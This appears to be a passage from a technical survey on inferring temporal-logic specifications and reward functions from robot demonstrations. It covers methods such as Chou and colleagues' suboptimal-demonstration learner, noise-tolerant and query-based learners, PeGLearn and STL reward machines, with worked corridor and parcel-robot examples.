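For example, a robot might start at square 0 of a corridor where square 3 is red and square 7 is green. If the demonstrator walks it seven squares east and stops, the task might have been "visit red, then green" (F(red ∧ F green)), "visit both, in any order", or just "visit green". All three formulas fit, and more demonstrations in this corridor won't help, because the robot can't reach green without crossing red. Comparing the demonstrator with random behaviour won't help either, because a random run that reaches green must also cross red and so satisfies all three formulas.

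If the colours are swapped, so that green is at 3 and red is at 7, "visit green" takes 3 moves, "visit both" takes 7, and "red, then green" takes 11, because the robot has to walk to red and then four squares back. A demonstrator who walks back to green shows that the order matters, while one who stops at red shows that it doesn't.

This inference assumes that the demonstrator avoids unnecessary walking. The 11-move run also satisfies "visit both" and "visit green", and the only evidence against those formulas is that the demonstrator could have satisfied them with less walking. That evidence is weaker if the demonstrator tends to wander or a sensor misread a colour.

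Suppose instead that the robot is on a wide floor, with the colours in their original places. It could go round the red square and visit green first, but an efficient demonstrator would still cross red on the way to green. Further efficient demonstrations from the same start would not show whether red must come first, but one question to the demonstrator ("would green first, then red, also be acceptable?") would settle it.

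### Using effort as evidence

In *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022) base a method on the assumption about effort. They assume that the demonstrator tries to satisfy an unknown LTL formula at the lowest cost, such as by the shortest path, but may exceed it by a limited margin. The method needs only successful runs. They point out that demonstrating failures on a real robot, such as dropping a fragile object, can be unsafe.

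A demonstration may cost at most 1 + δ times as much as the lowest-cost run that satisfies the true formula, where δ is the margin. Any run that costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ must therefore break the true formula, so the program can produce its own examples of failure.

1. Find a formula of the current size that accepts every demonstration and rejects every run on the list of failures. The list starts empty. If there is no such formula, allow one more symbol.
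2. Ask a planner for a run that satisfies this formula in the same environment and costs less than the limit.
3. If the planner finds one, add it to the list of failures and go back to step 1. If there is none for any demonstration, return the formula.

In the corridor with green at 3, suppose the demonstrator takes 14 moves instead of 11. With δ = 0.5, the limit is 14/1.5, or about 9.3 moves. The program rejects "visit both", which can be satisfied in 7 moves, and keeps "red, then green", which takes at least 11. Any δ from 0.28 to just under 1 gives the same answer. With δ = 0, the limit would be 14 and the program would wrongly reject the true formula. With δ = 1.5, the limit would be 5.6 and "visit both" would survive. Chou and colleagues note more generally that many formulas share the same lowest cost, so the costs fall into a few separate groups, and a rough value of δ is often enough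 to pick the right group.

To estimate δ, they have the demonstrator repeat the task and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard statistical model for minimum values, to the costs. The lower end of the fitted distribution estimates the lowest possible cost. In a simulated test with 25 imperfect runs, the best run cost 3.274 and the true minimum was 3.25. The estimated minimum, lowered by a confidence margin, was 3.248, which gave δ = 0.008, just above the true value of 0.007. The method assumes that the costs are independent draws from one distribution, which may not hold for a person who improves with practice.

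Searching for more efficient runs is slow, so the program can also apply a quicker check, which Chou and colleagues call spec-optimality. Suppose a path bends to touch two regions, and the candidate formula is "visit one region or the other". Dropping either visit would shorten the path and still satisfy the formula. An efficient demonstrator would have made only one visit, so the program rejects the formula without calling the planner. The check cannot distinguish "visit both" from "visit one, then the other", because dropping a visit violates both formulas.

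### Finding the edges of a region

The methods in the previous section needed someone to define propositions such as "near the shelf" in advance. Chou and colleagues can also infer the region in which a proposition holds. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at any path that no small change can improve. In simplified form, suppose the robot must be inside a region at some moment, and write the region as g(x, θ) ≤ 0, where x is the robot's position and θ holds the unknown edges. If c is the cost of the path, then at that moment

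∇c + λ∇g = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λ · g(x, θ) = 0.

The gradient ∇c shows how the cost would change if the robot's position shifted slightly, and λ measures how strongly the region's edge constrains the path. Where the path has the lowest cost it could have without the region, ∇c is zero, so λ can be zero and the path shows little about the edges. At a detour, ∇c is not zero, so λ must be positive. The last condition then forces g to be zero, which means the robot is exactly on the edge. The program therefore learns about the edges from the demonstrator's detours.

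Real demonstrations do not satisfy these equations exactly, so the program can look for the edges that come closest to satisfying them. Chou and colleagues warn that the edges may be wrong if the demonstrations are very inefficient, but they consider the structure of the formula less sensitive to this problem.

Several sets of edges may still explain the same demonstrations. To test whether a point is certainly inside a region, the program assumes the point is outside and checks whether any edges still satisfy all the conditions. If none do, the point must be inside. This test never wrongly declares a point inside when the formula's structure and the cost function are known and the demonstrations are locally optimal. A planner can then aim only for points that are certainly inside.

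In a small comparison, the demonstrator took a detour through an unknown box on the way to a goal. TeLEx, an earlier program that looks for regions that fit the demonstrations tightly, returned different boxes on different attempts because many boxes were equally tight. The KKT method recovered the true box.

### From a coffee run to a real arm

In a simulated version of the red-and-green problem, a point robot had to fetch a mug, go to a coffee machine and then go to a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. Chou and colleagues gave the program the location of everything on the map. From one demonstration, the program learned to avoid the obstacles, to fetch the mug before going to the coffee machine, and to reach both the coffee machine and the goal. It did not learn to visit the coffee machine before the goal, because on that map the best possible run was equally good with or without this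 rule.

They then added one demonstration on a second map, where the demonstrator doubled back to the coffee machine before going to the goal. The program's first formula required visiting the three places in any order. The planner found a more efficient run that satisfied this formula, and the program's next formula was the true one. They used that formula to plan a route on a third map.

The next test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to press a tap, grasp a cup and deliver it without tilting it. A person gave two demonstrations in virtual reality, and Chou and colleagues set δ to 0.7. The program also had two irrelevant propositions, one about a second cup and one about an area where the robot could hand the cup over. It found the true formula on the third attempt, and each attempt took about 30 minutes. Both demonstrations passed through the handover area, but the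 formula left it out because going there made the motion no less efficient and all the symbols available to the formula were needed for the actual task.

This might also reduce extra rules such as "fork before spoon", which Shah and colleagues' program inferred at the dinner table, because a habit that takes no extra effort gives this method no reason to add a rule. But if a demonstrator always detours past a colleague's desk to say hello, the method has to account for the detour and may infer that the desk is part of the task.

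In a third test, a simulated quadrotor had to visit three places and avoid a building. The program inferred the regions, the formula and the weights of the cost function together in about 44 minutes. With one demonstration, it confused the building with one of the places to visit. With two or more, it found the right formula, and with all four it also recovered the cost weights exactly.

Chou and colleagues also used a real robot arm. A person demonstrated the task once in virtual reality by putting a soup can in a box, delivering the box upright, and then moving a packet of crackers to a second delivery point. Nine of the 15 propositions were about irrelevant objects. The program took five minutes to reject 13 formulas and return the true one. The real arm then carried out the task with different furniture and the objects in new positions.

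Chou and colleagues gave the search considerable help. They defined special operators for the task, such as "whenever the box is held, the soup is held too, and the box is held at some point". They also fixed how many of each operator the program could use, and these numbers match the true formula except for one unused "eventually". Someone who did not know the formula would have to try other combinations. Chou and colleagues show one successful delivery and give no success rate.

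The basic loop provably returns the shortest formula that explains the demonstrations as optimal, provided that each demonstration is locally optimal, the true formula is within the search space, and the planner always finds a lower-cost run if one exists. The planner used in the experiments can miss such runs. If the cost function is also unknown, the search might never finish. The shortest formula can still be incomplete, as with the first coffee map. But each rejected formula comes with a lower-cost run that it would have allowed, and a reader can look at that run to see what the formula was missing.

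### When the recording is wrong

So far the recordings have been accurate, even if the demonstrator was inefficient. But if a faulty sensor fails to detect the red square, the recording of a correct run appears to violate the formula.

Fahim and colleagues address noise in recorded runs that someone has labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. They assume that each recording contains at most k errors, where an error is a proposition recorded as true when it was false, or the reverse. The number of such differences between two runs of equal length is their Hamming distance. For each recording, the program lists every run within distance k, and at least one of these should agree with the label.

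For example, a recording might have two propositions, *a* and *b*, with only *a* true at the first step and only *b* true at the second. With k = 1, the group has five runs.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | *b* at every step? | *a* at some step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as recorded | *a* | *b* | no | yes |
| *a* removed from step 1 | none | *b* | no | no |
| *b* added to step 1 | *a*, *b* | *b* | yes | yes |
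| *a* added to step 2 | *a* | *a*, *b* | no | yes |
| *b* removed from step 2 | *a* | none | no | yes |

If the label is "acceptable", the formula "*b* at every step" remains possible, because the sensor may have missed *b* at the first step. If the label is "unacceptable", "*a* at some step" remains possible, because the sensor may have reported *a* by mistake.

The groups grow quickly with k. A recording with four steps and three propositions has 12 true-or-false entries, so its group has 13 runs for k = 1, 79 for k = 2 and 794 for k = 4. A large k also weakens the evidence. In the two-step example, k = 4 allows every possible two-step run, so a recording with either label fits any formula that accepts some two-step runs and rejects others.

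The search uses the yes-or-no variables described earlier for formulas of a fixed size, plus one variable z for each run in each group. Setting z to 1 selects that run, and a selected run has to agree with the label. For each recording, the program then computes

(1/|T|) × (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − zₘ),

where |T| is the number of recordings and m is the number of runs in the group. The product is 0 if the program has selected at least one run, and 1 otherwise. The sum over all recordings is therefore the share of recordings that the formula fails to explain. A solver minimises this share, and the program looks for the smallest formula that keeps it below a chosen limit. This kind of problem, with true-or-false variables and a numerical objective, is called pseudo-Boolean optimisation.

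Fahim and colleagues compared their method with Flie, an earlier learner that tolerates wrong labels but treats the recordings as accurate. Their method lets a user name propositions that the formula must contain, so they also tested a modified Flie with this option. They generated runs from known formulas and corrupted the runs. Under one formula, whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four tests, their method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature. In the fourth test, it returned a long formula that is hard to interpret.

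They also tried six common patterns, written here with propositions p and q.

| True formula | Modified Flie | New method |
|---|---|---|
| G(q → G p) | q → G p | G(q → p) |
| F q → (¬p U q) | (p → q) U q | ¬p U q |
| G ¬p | ¬p | ¬p |
| (G ¬p) ∨ F(p ∧ F q) | q → X p | (q → p) U p |
| F p | p | p |
| F q → (p U q) | p U q | p U q |

The new method didn't recover any of the six formulas exactly. Fahim and colleagues say that it recovered part of the timing in five of them, but two of its answers, "¬p" and "p", have no temporal operator and only describe the first step, which leaves four. The two learners' results are equivalent for four of the six patterns, which is more than the table suggests. The formulas (p → q) U q and ¬p U q accept the same runs, because until q first holds, "p implies q" means "not p". Plain Flie did much worse than either learner, which suggests that much of the improvement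 came from naming the propositions and not from modelling the errors.

Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary. The method needs unacceptable runs as well as acceptable ones, and someone has to know the largest number of errors in a recording. It covers only misread values. If the recorder skips a time step, the true run is longer than the recording, so it isn't in the group.

### Asking about a run

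Asking a teacher about a run can supply evidence that no efficient demonstration would provide. In Roy and Huang's method, a teacher labels runs on which two formulas disagree, and longer target formulas require more questions. When the questions could be about any sequence of events, the method needed an average of 10.6 labelled runs for formulas with two symbols and 20.9 for those with seven. Both averages include the ten initial runs. The program was given the target's length to within one symbol.

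Restricting the questions to runs that are possible in a given environment saves effort but limits what the program can learn. In a simulated taxi task, "reach the destination with the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then reach the destination with the passenger" accept the same possible runs, because the taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up. Roy and Huang call such formulas equivalent relative to the environment, and the three formulas for the first corridor are another example. The program can return any of the three without error, but the choice matters when someone uses the formula in a building with a different layout. The program has to ask about an imaginary run, such as one that reaches green without touching red, to separate them without moving the robot.

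The program can also return a wrong formula if it stops asking questions too early. Comparing every rival always led to the target, but Roy and Huang also tested a version that compares its current guess with only three rivals in each round and stops when none of the three leads to a question. In the simulated environments, this version returned a wrong formula in 135 of 320 runs. The three rivals were often rewordings of the current guess, and formulas that really differed were further down the list.

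Testing the final formula on random runs did not reliably catch the errors. If P random runs all agree with the formula, we can be 95% confident that it misjudges at most about 3/P of such runs, which is 5% for 60 runs and 1% for 300. But 300 random runs exposed only 21 of the 135 wrong formulas. The others disagreed with the true formula on at most about 0.2% of random runs. An error in a rule about a rare hazard can go undetected this way, because a robot moving at random seldom meets the hazard.

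The teacher can also give hints by answering questions such as "Is something required missing?" or "Do any events happen in the wrong order?", so that the program can focus on formulas of the matching kind. Correct hints reduced the number of labelled runs by up to 16%. With a wrong hint, the program still found the target every time if it used the hint only to decide which formulas to compare first, but only 54% to 74% of the time if it used the hint to exclude formulas. People are likely to give some wrong hints, so using hints only to set the order seems safer.

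### When the explanation is a state machine

State machines have similar ambiguities. The reward machine for the parcel robot gives a reward of 1 when the robot goes from *carrying* to *done*. The best policy stays the same if we double this reward, add potential-based shaping, rename the internal states, or split *carrying* into two copies that work in the same way. Even someone who knew the demonstrator's whole policy could recover the machine only up to changes like these.

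Demonstrations reveal the machine's memory only if the demonstrator acts differently in the same place after different histories. The parcel robot goes north from the start square when it doesn't have the parcel and east when it does, so its machine needs at least two internal states before the task is done. If the shelf were on the way to the door, the robot would always act the same way in a given square, and a machine with one internal state would explain its behaviour. If moves can fail, a record of positions without actions shows even less, because a slip to the north looks the same as a decision to go north.

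Asking whether a run is acceptable helps more directly in learning a state machine than in learning a formula. Roy and Huang note that the Myhill–Nerode relation closely links an automaton's observed behaviour to its internal structure, and that temporal logic has no equally direct link. Two histories can share an internal state if every continuation is acceptable after both or after neither. For the parcel robot, going to the door is acceptable after a visit to the shelf but not before. One question about each history is therefore enough to show that the machine needs a different state for each.

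### Matching the remedy to the data

| What the data look like | What to try | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Several formulas fit, and the cheapest runs are the same for all of them | a demonstration on a map where the weaker formulas allow a cheaper run, or a question about a run on which the formulas disagree | an efficient demonstrator, or someone who can judge runs |
| No possible run in this environment separates the formulas | a question about an imaginary run, or a demonstration in another environment | nothing, if the robot will never leave this environment |
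| The runs complete the task but take detours | repeated demonstrations to estimate δ, then a search for cheaper runs | a cost function and a capable planner |
| Nobody knows exactly where a region begins | the KKT conditions | demonstrations that are close to locally optimal and touch the region's edge |
| Sensors sometimes misread a proposition | groups of runs within Hamming distance k | acceptable and unacceptable runs, and a known limit on errors |
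| Some labels are wrong | a learner that may leave a limited share of runs unexplained | a reasonable guess at that share |
| The formula contains a rule that may be a habit | a question about a run that breaks only that rule | someone who knows the task |
| The demonstrator acts differently in the same place at different times | a temporal formula or a state machine | runs that reach the place after different histories |

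## Turning a specification and demonstrations into a reward

The learner still needs a reward after a program has inferred a formula or a person has written one. The simplest reward is 1 for a run that satisfies the formula and 0 for any other, but a learner that starts out moving at random may take a very long time to receive its first 1. Most tasks also have several specifications that compete. A parcel robot that keeps further from the wet floor may take longer to reach the door, and the two formulas don't specify how much delay an extra metre of clearance is worth. Demonstrations can help with both problems, because they show a route that works and how the demonstrator made the trade-off.

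### Scoring and ranking the demonstrations

In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), a person writes the specifications in signal temporal logic (STL) and sorts them into hard ones, which must hold at every moment (avoid obstacles), and soft ones, which describe goals and preferences (reach the goal, and do it quickly). The person also draws arrows from each specification to those that depend on it. A specification's weight is the total number of specifications minus the number that come before it along the arrows. If "stay off the wet floor" comes first, "reach the door" second and "be quick" last, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. A softmax, which raises e to each weight and divides each result by their sum, turns these into about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

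The program then builds the reward.

1. Compute the robustness of each demonstration on each specification, and rescale the values to a common range.
2. Multiply these values by the weights and add them up. The sum is the demonstration's score, r.
3. If the demonstration satisfies the hard specifications, let the reward rise along it, so that step l of L gets (l/L) · r. If it breaks one, give r only to the states where it does so, and zero to the rest.
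4. Rank the demonstrations by score, with rank 1 for the worst. Multiply each one's rewards by its rank, add them up state by state, and normalise the result.

Suppose a run of four steps satisfies the whole specification and scores 0.8. Its states get 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which draws the learner towards the end of the run. A second run crosses the wet floor and scores −0.5. Only the wet square gets this penalty, because a correct run may well pass through the other squares. Before normalisation, the reward is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 at the last state of the good run and −0.5 at the wet square.

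Puranic and colleagues write that a run that breaks a hard specification has a negative reward, but their weighted sum does not guarantee this. With the weights above, a robot that strays slightly onto the wet floor (−0.1) and does very well on the other two specifications (0.9 each) scores about +0.23, so step 3 would reward the wet square. In their grid worlds, the obstacles did receive heavy penalties. The problem is more likely in tasks where a run can break a hard specification by a small amount.

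Puranic and colleagues also call the reward non-Markovian, since the score depends on the whole run. But the learner receives one number per state, so the parcel robot again has no reason to leave the start square to the north on its first visit and to the east on its second. For tasks with several goals, they solve this outside the reward by training one policy for each leg (start to shelf, shelf to door), joining the legs in every possible order, and keeping the order with the highest robustness on the soft specifications. The number of orders grows from two for two goals to 720 for six, so it helps if the person can fix the order in advance.

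### Training the learner

Puranic and colleagues train with a modified form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Their version ends a run as soon as the learner reaches the goal or breaks a hard specification. After each move, it also adds to the reward the robustness of the run so far on the hard specifications.

Ending the run is a simple safeguard, because a learner that touches the wet floor loses all the reward it could have earned later. Adding robustness to the reward may change the best policy, although Puranic and colleagues say that it behaves like potential-based shaping and so leaves that policy unchanged. Potential-based shaping adds differences that cancel over a run, whereas robustness added at every step accumulates. A robot that has always kept at least two squares from any obstacle gets a bonus for each extra step,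 so it could increase its total reward by taking longer than necessary.

### The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

In the first tests, users demonstrated paths by clicking on grids of up to 10 by 10 squares. Each grid had two to four demonstrations, some of which hit an obstacle or stopped short of the goal. The learned policies satisfied all the specifications from the given starting square. Puranic and colleagues also used two simulated problems from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid with holes in it. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. The researchers divided the car's possible states into a 50-by-50 grid.

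They compared their method with maximum causal entropy IRL, which applies to rewards the principle that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia applied to formulas.

| Environment | Demonstrations, IRL | Demonstrations, STL method | Seconds, IRL | Seconds, STL method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 70 | 3 | 3.77 | 2.62 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 150 | 5 | 6.81 | 2.74 |
| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | 150 | 4 | 3.96 | 2.81 |
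| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 | 800 | 5 | 13.18 | 3.11 |
| Mountain Car | 10–20 | 2–3 | over 60 | 2.95 |

For the smallest grid, the paper's text gives 60 demonstrations instead of 70. IRL used only optimal demonstrations, while the STL method also used bad ones. On a 7-by-7 grid with two goals, IRL learned no usable reward even from 300 demonstrations, partly because it did not account for the agent having to visit both goals.

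These differences are large, but the two methods started with different information. IRL has to work out which squares to avoid from the paths alone, while the STL method has a formula about the distance to the nearest obstacle and a program that measures it. Puranic (2024) himself, in his doctoral thesis, *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations*, credits the improvement over earlier methods to the additional information in the specifications. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of a correct formula than for this particular way of building a reward. A learner with the formulas but no demonstrations would have helped to separate these two effects, but the 2021 experiments did not include one.

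The experiments included Q-learning with a hand-made reward, which explored for longer than the STL method in FrozenLake and Mountain Car. The STL method's rewards also transferred to some extent. With five demonstrations on one 8-by-8 FrozenLake map, the learner reached the goal on three other maps with the holes in new places. The maps had to be the same size because the rewards are assigned to particular squares.

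### Learning the weights from the demonstrations

The 2021 method needs a person to order the specifications. *Learning Performance Graphs From Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) presents PeGLearn, an algorithm that infers the order instead. PeGLearn builds a performance graph whose nodes are specifications and whose arrows run from those the demonstrators satisfied more strongly to those they satisfied less strongly.

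1. For each demonstration, draw an arrow from one specification to another if its robustness is higher by at least a small threshold ε. Label the arrow with the difference.
2. Average the labels over all the demonstrations.
3. Where arrows run both ways between two specifications, subtract the smaller label from the larger. Keep the stronger arrow if the remainder is at least ε, and otherwise drop both.

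Apart from the effect of the threshold, this orders the specifications by their average robustness. The weights then follow from the graph as before.

If a single demonstration has robustness 2, 1 and 0 on three specifications, and we leave out the rescaling for simplicity, the graph ranks the specifications in that order. Their weights are again 3, 2 and 1, or about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 after the softmax. The demonstration's score is 2 × 0.665 + 1 × 0.245 + 0 × 0.090, or about 1.575. With equal weights it would be 1, and with the weights reversed it would be about 0.425. No other assignment of these three weights gives a higher score, so PeGLearn always chooses the order that scores the demonstrator highest.

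Puranic and colleagues tested whether this order works as well as a manual one. On grids where moves failed 20% of the time, policies trained with learned weights succeeded in 80% of 100 trials, compared with 81% for manual weights. In a simple simulation of a car passing a parked vehicle, the learned weights assigned high and low rewards in sensible places.

A harder test used a detailed simulation of the MiR100, a wheeled robot common in industry. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. The positions of the robot, goal and obstacles changed in every run, so no two demonstrations were alike. The 30 demonstrations came from a partly trained program, and in half of them the robot hit something or ran out of time. Puranic and colleagues used five specifications, which covered the goal, two kinds of speed limit, the obstacles and the time. A neural network extended the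 resulting rewards to states that did not appear in the demonstrations. Puranic and colleagues then trained two standard learning algorithms on these rewards and on a reward designed by experts.

| Learning algorithm | Success with PeGLearn's reward | Success with the experts' reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 79% | 81% |
| D4PG | 90% | 93% |

With 100 trials for each figure, these differences are too small to mean much, so the learned reward was about as good as the experts'. The learners also succeeded far more often than the demonstrator.

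### Do people see the same order?

For a user study, one of the three researchers drove a simulated car in 15 videos, five in each of three driving styles. On an online platform, 146 people each watched the five videos of one style and rated how well the driver kept to the centre of the lane, respected the speed limit and kept a safe distance from the car ahead. Puranic and colleagues used these ratings to rank the three specifications, then calculated the share of positions at which this ranking differed from PeGLearn's.

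The average mismatch was 0.475 for PeGLearn, 0.660 for a random order, and 0.724 for an alternative that grouped the demonstrations and trained a classifier on the groups. PeGLearn's advantage over both was statistically significant, but PeGLearn still disagreed with the participants on nearly half the positions, and the alternative was a weak comparison because it did worse than chance. The study also tested only whether people and the program agree about what a driver did well, not whether those things should count for most in the reward.

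### Learning from a careless demonstrator

Suppose the three specifications in the example are "be quick" (robustness 2), "reach the door" (1) and "keep clear of the wet floor" (0). The demonstrator was in a hurry and only just missed the wet floor. PeGLearn gives clearance a weight of 0.090, the lowest of the three. A slower, more careful run with robustness 1, 1 and 2 scores about 1.09, below the hurried run's 1.575. If a person had ranked clearance first, the door second and speed last, the careful run would have scored about 1.665 and the hurried run about 0.425.

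Including the careful run among the demonstrations does not fix this. The average robustness values are then 1.5, 1 and 1, which gives weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the hurried run still scores higher, 1.36 to 1.21. The program therefore treats the hurried run as the better example and teaches the learner to hurry too.

Even a careful demonstrator can have a small margin. If the only corridor to the door runs along the edge of the wet floor, every demonstration will have low robustness there. PeGLearn would then give clearance the least weight, even though the narrow route makes mistakes easier.

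Something similar appears in a set of surgical recordings that Puranic and colleagues analysed in a supplement to the paper. Eight surgeons performed basic tasks such as tying knots, and an expert surgeon's ratings took the place of robustness. Compared with the intermediate group, the experts had higher ratings for overall performance than for "respect for tissue", which concerns the force they used. Puranic and colleagues suggest that experts concentrate more on overall performance and flow because they often perform several operations in a row. This may describe the surgeons accurately, but few people would want a surgical robot to learn from it that respect for tissue matters less.

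PeGLearn assumes that the demonstrations accurately reflect what the demonstrators intended, an assumption that fails in these cases. It also assumes that at least one demonstration satisfies every specification, but the hurried run meets this condition, since a robustness of 0 counts as satisfied. Puranic and colleagues prove that a demonstration never scores lower than another if it is at least as robust on every specification. This result holds for any nonnegative weights, however, and it does not apply when a demonstration is more robust on one specification and less robust on another.

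Hard specifications offer more protection. In the grid worlds, Puranic and colleagues kept the two changes to Q-learning from 2021, so a run ended as soon as the learner broke a hard specification, whatever the weights. The near-equal success rates of 80% and 81% are therefore a poor test of the learned weights, because this safeguard would have hidden some of the damage from bad weights. The safeguard covers only the specifications that someone has marked as hard, and it doesn't prevent thin margins, so the hurried run would pass.

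A manual order protects against both problems if the person gets it right. Puranic and colleagues argue that it becomes impractical with many specifications because the number of possible orders grows quickly. If ties are allowed, there are 13 ways to order three specifications and 541 ways to order five. But the person has to write down only one order, and deciding that a few safety rules come first is not much work. A reasonable compromise would be to put the hard specifications first and let the demonstrations order the rest, but the PeGLearn experiments did not try this. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) instead corrects the demonstrations.

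### Using the specification inside inverse reinforcement learning

The hurried demonstrator could weaken the wet-floor rule because it was one term in a weighted sum. Other researchers keep IRL and give the formula a separate role.

*Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* (Wen, Papusha and Topcu, 2017) supplements the demonstrations with a co-safe LTL formula. A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it has a finite initial part that is enough to show this, as with "parcel, then door". The procedure automatically generates features that encode the formula. This could help in the parcel robot example, where Abbeel and Ng's loop stopped with a mixture of policies that matched the demonstrator on every feature but never delivered anything. A feature that is 1 when the robot reaches the door with the parcel would average 0.729 for the demonstrator and 0 for the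 mixture, so the loop would have to continue.

In *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021), the formula is an explicit constraint. The program looks for reward weights and a policy that behaves like the demonstrator, subject to

Pr(φ) ≥ λ,

where Pr(φ) is the probability that a run of the policy satisfies the formula φ, and a person chooses λ. With λ = 0.95, a hurried demonstrator can influence which policy the learner picks from those that avoid the wet floor at least 95% of the time, but cannot lower the 95%.

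The method is for learners that cannot see the full state, such as a robot whose camera can't see round a corner. The learner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and updates it with every observation. The demonstrator may have known more than the learner can see, and Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* that this gap makes ordinary IRL need too much data. The formula supplies some of the missing information. In simulated problems with tens of thousands of states, including some in the realistic Unity simulator, their algorithm used limited data to learn policies that satisfied the task and resembled the expert's behaviour.

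A constraint makes the problem unsolvable if no policy in the environment can reach the chosen λ. A probability also doesn't measure margins, so a robot that always clears the wet floor by a centimetre satisfies the rule as fully as one that stays a metre away.

Demonstrations sometimes contain no evidence of a rule. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy let an expert add LTL rules afterwards, for example about safety. Their system converts the rules into a differentiable loss, a penalty that a learning program can reduce through many small adjustments.

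### Robustness scores or an automaton

A robustness score can give the learner feedback at every step, whereas the automaton for the parcel task gives no reward until the delivery. But robustness depends on the past. Suppose the robot must always stay more than 0.3 m from the wet floor and is now 0.5 m away. If it has never been closer, its robustness so far is 0.2. If it once came as close as 0.2 m, its robustness is −0.1. The robot is in the same place in both cases, so a reward based on this score is not Markovian.

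One remedy is to include recent positions in the state, but even the four-square building has over a million possible sequences of ten squares. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that this approach becomes unmanageable for formulas that cover long periods. They instead turn the formula into an automaton with clocks. For "after visiting a target, return to the centre within 30 steps", the state needs to record only how long ago each unfinished obligation began, rather than every past position. The reward machine keeps a list of these clocks, with the probability of each internal state, and adds the list to the learner's state.

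The probabilities make the feedback gradual because the machine treats each measurement as slightly uncertain. In one example, a robot has to reach the region between 3 and 5 and return within one unit of time whenever it leaves. At position 3.1 it is only just inside, so the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 that it is inside and 0.4 that it has left. Half of the 0.4 goes to a new entry with a fresh clock, which earns no reward yet. The remaining probability of 0.8 earns the full reward of 0.1 per step, so the robot gets 0.08.

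Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 if its expected total reward is 1, the highest possible. This guarantee holds only at the maximum. The reward is spread over all the entries in the list, so a policy that always meets one obligation and never meets another can still earn a good part of it.

The method was tested on five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand. In the easier version, the learner had to visit one region and then another while staying within safe limits. In the harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The learners used for comparison received robustness as their reward. Some also received the last 5, 50 or 500 readings, and others used a neural network with memory.

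On the easier version, the reward machine quickly led to policies that always satisfied the formula, and it did better than the competing methods on every task except one, where they were competitive. On the harder version, the competing methods did much worse, while the reward machine still produced optimal or near-optimal policies. The competing methods differed from it in both reward and memory, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. A version of the machine without gradual feedback satisfied the formula about as often, but usually with smaller margins.

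The list of clocks has a fixed length (50 entries in these experiments). If too many obligations are open at once, the machine discards the new ones and treats them as failures.

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026), a person draws a small reward machine for the stages of the task and uses STL formulas to trigger the moves between them. This avoids translating the whole formula into an automaton, which can be large and hard to read. Most of the trigger formulas cover only a short period, so the learner can use their robustness without a long memory. Formulas about whole runs serve mainly to evaluate the learner after training.

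In one test, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On a 12-by-12 grid, the average reward over five training runs was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it, which is about what one success in five would give. The machine made no difference on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent without the machine was rewarded only for opening the door and had no record of which stage it had reached, so the result shows the value of breaking a task into stages more than the value of STL.

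Frequent feedback can also mislead a learner, as a cart-pole test showed. The cart had to visit region A and then stay in region B, with the pole upright. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some learners stopped at A and collected 2 points per step for the rest of the episode. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues described this behaviour in STL (the cart stays on A's side of the track for 300 consecutive steps) and ended any episode in which it occurred. The cart then learned the full task in all ten training runs.

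| Reward | Feedback | What the learner has to remember | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness spread along demonstrations | at states in the demonstrations, plus a check of the hard specifications | nothing within a leg | the number of possible orders of the goals |
| Robustness of the run so far | at every step | recent states, or the whole run | the period the formula covers |
| Automaton with clocks | at every step, gradual near boundaries | a list of running clocks | the number of obligations open at once |
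| Small machine with STL triggers | whatever the designer attaches to each move or stage | the current stage and a short window of readings | the number of stages |

Neither of the 2026 methods uses demonstrations, so a person still has to choose numbers such as the 1, 2 and 10 in the cart-pole task. In a driving simulation, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues balanced collisions, speed and a preference for the right-hand lane by adjusting the rewards and penalties by hand. Demonstrations could supply those numbers, as they do in PeGLearn, but the designer would then also have to guard against careless demonstrators.

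## Updating the reward as the learner improves on its demonstrations

PeGLearn and the 2021 method build the reward once, before training starts, and keep it fixed even if the learner finds a better way to do the task than anyone demonstrated.

Suppose the only demonstration takes a six-move detour to the door, and its score is 0.6. Rewards rise along a successful demonstration, so the six squares are worth 0.1, 0.2 and so on, up to 0.6 at the door. A two-move route also exists, through a square that no demonstration visited and that therefore has a reward of zero. With γ = 0.9, the detour earns about 1.35 in total, while the short route earns 0.81 × 0.6, or about 0.49. The learner may well find the short route by exploring, but it will drop it again because the detour pays more. (Pacing back and forth on the detour would pay more still.)

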